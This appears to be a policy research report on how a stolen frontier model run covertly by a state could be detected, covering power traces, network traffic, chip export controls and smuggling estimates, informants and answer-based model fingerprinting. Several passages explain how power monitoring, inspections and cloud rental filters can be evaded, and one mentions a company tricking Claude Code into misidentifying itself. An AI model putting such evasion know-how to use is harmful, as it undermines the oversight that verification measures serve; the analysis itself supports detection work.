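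score = average over all frames of (strength of the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

The strength is relative to the other frequencies in the same frame. A high score means a steady or slowly drifting rhythm is present. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of inference sites. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

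Inference scores low because it has no steady rhythm. The software constantly adds conversations to each batch and removes them, so successive steps take different amounts of work. In a mixture-of-experts model, the load on each expert also varies with the mix of requests. New prompts arrive at irregular times and cause short bursts of extra power use.

Kimpson and colleagues warn, however, that running a model can look like training when large batches of queued work repeat the same steps at regular intervals. A group of servers that only reads prompts can produce the same pattern. A thief's agents might well create this kind of load, and an inspector could then mistake a stolen model for a training run.

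The 96% figure also comes entirely from simulated data. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and did not check it against a real facility. Even if the method works as well in practice, a low score would mean only that the site is probably not training a large model, and a crypto mine or a cold-storage warehouse might get a low score too.

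Nor does a building's power use show reliably how much computing it does. The relationship is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The operator can change the energy used per operation, for example by using a different number format or running the chips at a different voltage. The same power reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computing this could hide on Nvidia A100s. They assumed that the inspector had a perfect meter and that the declared work took place. One schedule still hid extra computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. Their most cautious limit was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

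If the 41% limit also applied to H100s, a known data centre with about 24,000 of them could hide as much computing as the 10,000 H100-equivalent deployment without drawing suspicious amounts of power. This extrapolation is untested, and running a large model stresses memory more than arithmetic. But the estimate suggests that inspectors could not rule out a stolen model in a declared data centre from power use alone. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the limit to 5.9% with much stricter checks, including rerunning the declared work under the same conditions.

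### Could a power trace identify the model?

None of these methods identifies a particular model. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier works on unfamiliar models because it relies on features that many models share, so it is poor at identifying which one is running.

*Energon* (2025), a study of what an eavesdropper could learn from a chip's power and heat, provides the nearest result. It recorded the power use of an Nvidia A40 running several known models and found that each had a distinct pattern, which depended on design features such as the number of layers. A developer could make similar recordings of its own model and compare them with recordings from a suspect site.

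A match between the recorded pattern and the stolen model's would be good evidence if the model had an unusual design that its developer had never published. It would be weaker evidence if other models had a similar design, and it could not distinguish the original weights from a retrained version with the same layers. The batch size, serving software and type of chip would probably change the pattern, so the developer would have to reproduce the thief's setup fairly closely to make the comparison.

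Access to the chips is the larger obstacle. *Energon* used power readings from the chip, whereas a building's electricity supply combines the power used by thousands of chips and their cooling. Anyone able to attach a probe to a chip in a secret data centre could probably learn more by examining the servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats power sensors as devices for inspectors to install and secure at a site. It describes only one of its six main ways to verify an agreement, national intelligence work, as possibly feasible without the other side's consent.

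### How much traffic the text produces

An outsider might instead look at the data going in and out of a site. Ordinary compression can reduce text from about four bytes per token to about two. For 30,000 agents, roughly the number Anthropic reported on its main internal research platform, the output would be:

30,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 3 million bytes per second

This traffic amounts to 24 megabits a second, or about 260 GB a day. It would take up about a quarter of an office's 100-megabit connection, and a single high-definition film stream at the highest common quality can need nearly as much. At the same rate per agent, the smallest deployment would produce at most 0.3 megabits a second and the largest 320.

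Training spread over several sites generates far more traffic. The 1.6 terabits a second in the earlier two-city example is about 67,000 times the output of the 30,000 agents. But if each site took 100 steps between exchanges and compressed the data a hundredfold, the traffic would fall to 160 megabits a second, less than seven times the agents' output.

The calculation for inference leaves out what the agents read. Including it at DeepSeek's ratio of input to output would bring the total to about 110 megabits a second. In SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, a typical request had about 320 times as much input as output. If the software that directs such agents ran far from the chips and sent the whole history at every step, 30,000 agents writing at full speed would need almost 8 gigabits a second. Placing that software beside the chips would keep most of this traffic inside the building.

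Images and web pages add even more traffic. If 30,000 agents each worked on a remote computer and sent the model a 200-kilobyte screenshot every ten seconds, the screenshots would total 4.8 gigabits a second, or 200 times the text the agents write. If each agent also loaded a two-megabyte web page every minute, that would add another 8 gigabits a second. These sizes and intervals are illustrative, but they show that traffic depends more on what the agents do than on how much they write. The websites they visit would also have records of the visits.

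A site with high power use and little traffic might seem odd, because a commercial data centre of the same size usually exchanges large amounts of data with its customers. The mismatch would help an analyst rule out a video service or a cloud provider, but it wouldn't show that the site runs AI, because crypto mines also need little data for the power they use.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

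Encryption hides the content of messages, but an observer on the line could usually still see when a site was busy, how much data it exchanged and which network addresses it contacted. Regular traffic to an intelligence agency's offices would be revealing, and connections from thousands of households would suggest a public service.

Packet timing might also suggest that a language model is running. Many chat services send text to the user as the model writes it, so small packets leave the site in a steady stream after a short wait, unlike the traffic from file backups or video. The pattern is much harder to see when thousands of conversations share one encrypted link, or when the service sends each answer in one piece. Open-weight models produce the same kind of stream, so timing alone would be poor evidence that a model was stolen.

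The observer also needs access to a cable that carries the model's traffic. Inside a hostile state, that would require tapping the cable or hacking into the network. From abroad, the observer could see only traffic that crosses the border, and a state that kept the model for its own agencies would have little reason to send the model's traffic across it.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider outside traffic a weak signal even for a training site, where it consists mainly of occasional downloads and uploads. An operator can eliminate this traffic by disconnecting the training network from the outside. Inference normally needs a connection to its users, but this can be a cable within the same building. If the staff and the agents' software are on site, no traffic from the model has to leave the site. Studying the model and automating research could work this way, but hacking and serving the public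 require an outside connection at some point.

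## What export-control enforcers could see

Export controls give American officials records of who bought many of the chips needed to run a stolen model. Officials can sometimes trace where those chips went, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. The records are most useful against a country with few AI chips. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a deployment of 10,000 would use half a percent of them.

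A state can get chips to run a stolen model in four ways. It can buy new ones, either from abroad with a licence or from its own manufacturers. It can also obtain foreign chips by diversion, rent chips in another country's data centres, or reassign chips it already owns.

Analysts have studied China's supply of computing power most closely. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the country's capacity by source.

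| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main trace for American enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts and export licences |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Manufacturers' public reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Sales and shipping records in third countries |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Cloud companies' customer records |

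The first three rows total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Reassigned chips have no row because those three rows already include them. The estimate for smuggled chips alone has a range more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents wide, which is over eleven times the size of the largest deployment. An analyst therefore could not find a secret deployment by subtracting known uses from the total. Worldwide records of chip ownership also have gaps.

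### Buying new chips

A licensed purchase leaves the fullest record, because it gives the government a named buyer and a quantity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, used to presume it would refuse applications to sell advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for chips such as the H200. An independent US laboratory has to test the chips, the buyer has to follow screening procedures, and shipments to China cannot exceed half of what American customers receive.

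By May 2026, Commerce had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips arrived in August and that each company is allowed up to 100,000, most of which have to stay outside mainland China.

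By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures cited by Financial Express. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without publicly explaining why. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

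With 10,000 H200s, any one of those Chinese companies has enough chips for the third deployment. American officials know the companies' names, but if a company let a ministry use its chips, the records would still show it only as the original buyer. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have probably already passed the American licensing stage, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. They would add about 30% to China's 2025 stock.

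Licensing also works as a check only if officials have time to examine the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

A Chinese agency that buys from a Chinese manufacturer needs no American licence. ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents to some 1.25 million Huawei chips. Its figures come largely from company reports, which can show how many chips a manufacturer sold but not whether a few thousand went to a particular ministry. The drawback for the thief is that Chinese chips may not always perform as their makers promise, according to ChinaTalk, and a model can run very slowly at first on hardware that its software supports poorly.

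### How Epoch AI counts smuggled chips

Diverted chips leave invoices, customs declarations and company registrations in the countries they pass through, though some may be forged. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses court documents and press investigations to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing capacity, which implies a national total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

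Epoch reached this estimate by two routes. The first starts from chips that left the lawful supply chain. Epoch listed the cases that prosecutors or journalists had reported, which come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, for chips that never reached China, and for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

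The share detected affects the estimate most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch uses a median of about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The report's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Across the wider range, the total implied by the same allegations could vary by a factor of eight.

If 80% of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents had reached China and enforcers had found a quarter of all smuggling, the smuggled total would be about 900,000. Epoch's median for this route is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is lower at least partly because Epoch makes further deductions for the largest cases.

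The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, which it generally assumes is between 204 and 12,000. It then adds chips that buyers import directly, with a median assumption that vendors handle 82% of the trade. The result is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

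Epoch gives the first route more weight because indictments often state specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the second route's median, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging simulated results from the two raises the median.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk combined that figure with its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI converts the three estimates into comparable units.

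| Estimate | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, H100-equivalents | Total, H100-equivalents | Total, chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 466,000 |

Epoch's figures for the two years do not add up exactly to its total because all three are medians. Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates are closer in number of chips than in H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

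ChinaTalk's total also seems slightly too high on its own assumptions. ChinaTalk treats CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but many of those chips were older A100s, and by Epoch's conversion they amount to 103,000 H100-equivalents. Correcting this would reduce the total to about 415,000.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch took much of its vendor model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, so a mistake by CNAS about the number of vendors could affect all three. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. When ChinaTalk added the allegations from a single indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro, its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, an increase seven times the number of chips the third deployment needs.

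### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger one, the Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested a company executive. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

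The indictment specifically alleges only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the servers reached China, so Epoch's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The charges had not been proven in court when Epoch published its study in April 2026. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, which suggests that other secret investigations may now be under way.

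The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. A Bloomberg investigation found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the 50,000 missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, since the missing chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

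By November 2026, the Justice Department was criminally investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China, according to an NBC News report cited in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The company says it obeys export-control law and will cooperate. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche confirmed an investigation into a possible violation of export laws. Press reports up to early December mention no charges against Megaspeed.

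Even strong suspicion did not lead to quick action. According to HeadTopics, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named on it. He accused the Commerce Department of obstructing this.

The remaining cases are much smaller and include alleged schemes involving six to about 10,000 chips. The largest of these would have supplied the whole third deployment for about $250 million. Enforcers clearly find some small schemes, but Epoch's 25% is the share of all smuggled computing capacity that has been discovered, not the chance of catching a particular buyer. Two huge cases make up most of the discovered capacity, so the chance of catching someone who needs only 1,000 chips could be much lower.

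Late discovery can also be useful. Epoch points out that catching a repeat offender exposes the earlier shipments. But the broker may know only the next reseller, and the chips may since have changed hands.

### The order that triggered an inspection

One smuggling case involved an inspection by Nvidia. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI estimates that the order consisted of 2,400 chips at about $50,000 each. The order was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to visit the site and check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

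At that price, the four deployments would cost $5 million, $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion. If the buyer placed a single order, the two largest deployments would almost certainly trigger the same inspection, and the smallest probably would not. The $50 million order would be less than half the size of William's, so whether it triggered an inspection would depend on where Nvidia sets the limit, which is unknown.

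The rule applies to the size of each order, though, and a deployment can grow over several orders. One Chinese vendor told the New York Times that companies usually bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The inspection also served to protect expensive equipment. An inspector who found 2,400 chips correctly installed at an appliance company would have had good reason to ask why the company needed them, but Epoch still counts them as smuggled.

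Buyers of smuggled chips may do without such visits and the manufacturer's help. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. This would be less of a problem for someone running a stolen model than for someone training one, because separate copies of a model run independently.

### Using chips that are already in place

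The least visible option is to run the stolen model in an existing data centre. The model's weights are files of at most a few terabytes, which can be loaded onto servers previously used for another model. The operator needs no export licence, supplier or customs declaration. Satellite images would show no new building or cooling equipment, and the site would need no new electricity connection.

The table compares the four deployments with China's two million H100-equivalents and with Epoch's median for smuggled chips.

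| H100-equivalents | Share of China's stock | Share of smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 15% |

These shares are for the end of 2025, and China has added chips since then. Even a deployment of 100,000 chips is smaller than the margin of error in any serious estimate of China's total.

Reassigning chips takes them away from their previous work, so a company that gave up 10,000 chips might delay a model of its own or have less capacity to sell. Outsiders would have trouble tracing such a delay to a secret project, because AI companies run short of chips for many ordinary reasons. A smaller deployment might displace no other work, since it could use systems that serve office workers and are idle for most of the night.

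The same approach would be much riskier in a country with few chips. If a state had only 20,000 H100-equivalents, running the stolen model on 10,000 would take half of them away from universities and companies, whose staff would notice. The state would probably need to buy new chips, and its purchases would stand out more in sellers' records.

### The H20

The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, makes up a large part of China's existing chip stock. The limits restricted arithmetic speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but left it with a lot of fast memory. China imported nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports itself.

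Epoch counts these imports as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 does about 0.15 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the number of chips is:

220,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.5 million

ChinaTalk gives a more exact figure of 1,495,352. It describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference, and cites this as an example of what H100-equivalents leave out.

How fast a model writes text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and can fetch about 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 trillion for the H100. The H20's arithmetic units are fully busy with about 37 conversations in a batch, while the H100's need about 300. With small batches, the H20 can write slightly faster than the H100, even though the H100 counts for almost seven times as much computing power.

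An eight-chip H20 server also has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits, which eight H100s cannot do. For each H100-equivalent of computing power, H20s provide about eight times as much memory and bandwidth as H100s.

How fast a chip reads a long new prompt depends on its arithmetic speed, and by that measure an H20 is worth only about a seventh of an H100. China's 1.5 million H20s are therefore equivalent to about 220,000 H100s for reading, but could match 1.5 million or more for writing in small batches. Agents that work through long histories fall in between, because they reuse stored results but also process new text from files and web pages.

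China's capacity to run models is therefore larger than the figure of two million H100-equivalents, perhaps closer to three million for work that depends mainly on memory, and a covert deployment would take a smaller share of it. The deployment could also use chips that China imported lawfully, which American prosecutors would have no reason to look for. Ten thousand H20s are one in 150 of those imports.

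### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing capacity in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several cases. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries.

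The INF Tech deal would supply about 5,000 H100-equivalents, and the Tencent deal more than 30,000. Either amount would be enough for serious use of a stolen model, and the customers did not have to import any chips into China.

A thief who rents, however, has to put the stolen weights on machines that somebody else controls. The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and how much data goes in and out. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. If one examined a suspect server, it might find the weights, and the developer could compare them with its own files to settle both use detection and model attribution.

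Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American intelligence agencies can also collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners outside the country. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries, where American officials have fewer legal and practical means of surveillance. A foreign agency with a stolen model would have an even stronger reason to avoid American clouds, and perhaps to avoid renting computing power altogether.

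Officials who watch rented chips have mostly worried about training. Tan suggests, for example, that BIS could examine licence applications only for clusters larger than a frontier training run requires. The Grok 4 run needed about 145,000 H100s by the earlier estimate, so even a filter set at a tenth of that size would miss every deployment of up to 10,000 chips. Tan also describes INF Tech's 2,300 chips as enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train one. Someone who already had a trained model could run thousands of agents on them.

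A filter that looked for thousands of chips linked by very fast connections would likewise miss copies of a stolen model running in separate data centres. Tan warns that customers can also hide behind shell companies or divide their work among clusters. A cloud company might then see only a few ordinary rentals, each under a different name.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Most of this renting was legal, or appeared to be, until late 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's guide *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. On 19 November, BIS brought in a rule that does cover it. BIS now also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some mockery.

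Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing capacity. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which a chip's arithmetic speed determines:

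total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, far fewer than a training run uses. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The three larger deployments would exceed the threshold, but the smallest would do so only if the data centre's other Chinese customers brought the total above it.

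The threshold applies to single data centres and to the combined total of linked ones. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters must also obtain the data centre's records of who owns its customers. If the operator does not provide them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

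These records could help find a rented deployment, but they describe customers and quantities of chips, not the models being run. A front company that passed the ownership checks would look like any other customer. The records' unit of measurement, like the H100-equivalent, doesn't account for memory.

The rule adds licence requirements for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts many American-owned buyers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to report their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures could reveal a site that uses too little electricity to be running all the chips it imported.

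In the same rule, BIS abolished an export control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025 as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI technology, which BIS never enforced. Stealing a company's files remains a crime, but export officials no longer have this control as a reason of their own to track where weights go.

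### Checking where the chips are

An export officer can also visit the buyer's site and count the chips, which American officials call an end-use check. BIS has too few people to do this often. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, showing that BIS was already struggling to monitor hardware exports before it took on remote access.

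On 30 November, Nvidia promised to do more of this work itself. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a program that reports which chips a data centre has and where they are. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips. The site checks could reveal a gap such as the one at Megaspeed, but would not show where the missing chips had gone.

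Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. Infobae lists the options as site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals that report a chip's position when it connects. MIT Technology Review describes the signals as the hardest option to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found them the cheapest.

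The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements potentially unworkable in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In October, Nvidia described known diversion as negligible compared with the capacity China already has, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of that capacity.

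In early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill. According to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Match Act could slow China's production of new chips but would not affect the chips it already has.

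The Chip Security Act would also take time to have any effect. A March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which a buyer could prepare for, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. She says she has no legal expertise, but predictable inspections are a familiar weakness in arms control.

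The version she quotes applies to chips exported or transferred after the requirement begins. Chips that stay where they are, including China's H20s, would not need a tracking mechanism, and Huawei's chips fall outside American export rules. Even a working signal would give only a chip's location, so it would not reveal a stolen model running on a chip that was in a known data centre with its lawful owner.

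Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. Unlike the Chip Security Act, this law could stop diverted chips from working. However, it would not prevent a lawful owner from loading stolen weights unless the licence also limited which models a chip could run.

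## People, intercepts and the model's own outputs

Chips, buildings and power meters cannot show which model a site runs. That evidence has to come from a person inside the project, from the project's files and messages, or from the model's answers. A small piece of the weight file would show that someone had stolen the model, and a developer who can query a suspect model can come close to identifying it. A rival's unexplained success at hacking or research is much weaker evidence, mainly because distillation can produce some of the same abilities without a theft.

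### Who has to know

Builders and electricians need to know only that a site exists. Technicians who replace failed chips can see that the site runs AI, but not necessarily which model. Only the team that stole the model, the engineers who get it running and the officials in charge have to know where it came from. Its users don't need to know, although some might recognise the model from its answers.

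Large sites need staff day and night. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and about five once holidays and illness are included. The table below starts from five people per post, but its numbers are rough guesses based on the tasks involved, not counts from real projects.

| Case | Builders and installers | Permanent site staff | People who must know the model is stolen |
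|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | Fewer than 10 | 1–5 | 10–30 |
| 1,000 | 10–50 | 5–20 | 10–40 |
| 10,000 | Hundreds | 20–60 | 15–60 |
| 100,000 | Thousands | 100–400 | 20–100 |
| Frontier training run | Thousands | 100–400 | None, but several hundred specialists know what they are building |

The last column grows slowly because the same engineers can load the same files onto ten servers or ten thousand. A thief who uses an existing data centre also needs no builders. A secret training project would need several hundred people to prepare data, run experiments and keep more than 100,000 chips working together. Colleagues elsewhere might notice if that many specialists stopped publishing.

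A simple formula gives the chance that at least one person informs:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Here n is the number of people who know, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that any one of them informs in a given year. If p is one in a thousand, 30 people who run a stolen model for three years have about a 9% chance of producing an informant. A training project with 500 people has about a 39% chance in one year. This value of p is invented, and the real value would differ greatly between countries. The formula also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, but a foreign agency would look for an engineer who was in debt or had doubts about the work.

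### What an informant could prove

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That limit is about a sixth of the smallest deployment. The treaty would combine whistleblowers with state intelligence, supply-chain records, power data and inspections to find hidden chips, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check for banned research.

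These methods would work less well against a state running a stolen model. The state would have signed no such treaty, so nobody could require its engineers to give interviews. A whistleblower would have to take a great personal risk to approach a foreign government, a journalist or the developer.

A foreign agency might also fail to recognise a useful source. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that case officers, who recruit and handle foreign sources, need basic training in AI. Without it, an officer who hears something important about model security or export-control evasion may not report it. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, is writing about what agencies should do, not describing current operations.

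He also thinks AI workers may have unusual motives. Many have doubts about their work, and some care more about the dangers of AI than about which country leads. But AI makes surveillance cheaper. Security services can use it to search camera footage and recordings for signs of secret meetings, which makes contact with a source more dangerous.

Mulligan warns that people with plausible job titles could use a language model to invent intelligence and sell it. Someone who falsely claimed to work on a stolen model could support the story with hundreds of real answers from that model, bought through the developer's public service. Answers from an unreleased model would be much harder to fake.

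A piece of the weight file would be better proof. Suppose a source copied 1,000 consecutive weights, about a kilobyte at 8 bits each. The developer could search its own files for the same sequence. Even if each weight had a one-in-ten chance of matching by accident, the chance that all 1,000 would match at a given position would be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the thief had retrained the model or rounded its weights differently, the developer would have to look for a close match, probably with a longer piece. A match would prove that the weights had leaked, but not that anyone was running them.

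### Intercepts and access to the thief's network

An intelligence agency can also intercept the project's communications or break into its computers. Even if encryption hides the content, records of who contacts whom could link the hackers who stole the weights to engineers at a particular data centre, showing the agency where to look.

Messages that name the model are more specific but can mislead. The Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). An eavesdropper who heard engineers there discussing Claude might think they had stolen it, when they were only using accounts on Anthropic's service.

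Little is public about how much American agencies can intercept inside such companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so its part in the advisory might suggest that intercepts contributed. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot don't give the evidence for what they list, which is the American models each company queried and what it wanted from them. The AI companies' own records could have supplied much of this. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic traced accounts to specific researchers from information attached to their requests. A developer would have no such records for a stolen copy of its model, because requests to that copy would not go through the developer.

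An agency that got into the servers could copy part of the weight file or examine the model's internal calculations, which researchers call white-box access. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that such access is rarely available for models in use. It would be especially hard if the thief kept the servers off the internet, because the agency would need someone on site. The quick break-in at Anthropic's business systems is a poor guide here, because a secret state project would probably be more isolated.

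### Comparing the model's answers

A developer without access to the servers can still try to recognise its model by asking it questions, a method called black-box fingerprinting. Two models trained separately may both answer most questions correctly, but they tend to make different mistakes. A copy makes many of the same mistakes as the original, often even after further training.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice exam questions for this. They first put 3,000 questions to the original model, with each question's answer options in several different orders. They then keep questions that the model gets wrong in the same way each time, with a clear preference for the wrong option. They discard those where an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. With four options in four orders, the full test takes 160 queries,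 plus some to find a question format that the suspect model handles well. The score is:

score = answers that match the original's ÷ all answers

In one example, a retrained version of the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen model matched the original on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. The related models included versions that had been trained further, merged with other models or compressed. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs, the method detected 86 of the 98 related ones, or 88%. It detected 93.5% in a second test that varied the instructions and settings of the suspect models.

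Two other methods did much worse in the same comparison. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* uses prompts designed to make the original model prefer one word over another, then checks whether the suspect model has the same preferences. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measures how a model's answers change when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the first method caught 7% of related pairs and the second caught 19%.

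Part of the gap came from differences in how the models received their prompts. When the original was a chat model, as a stolen frontier model probably would be, the second method caught 47% and *Stemma* 86%. When every model received plain text, the best competing method caught 82% and *Stemma* 90%. Zhang and colleagues ran all these comparisons, so the other methods might do better if their own developers ran them.

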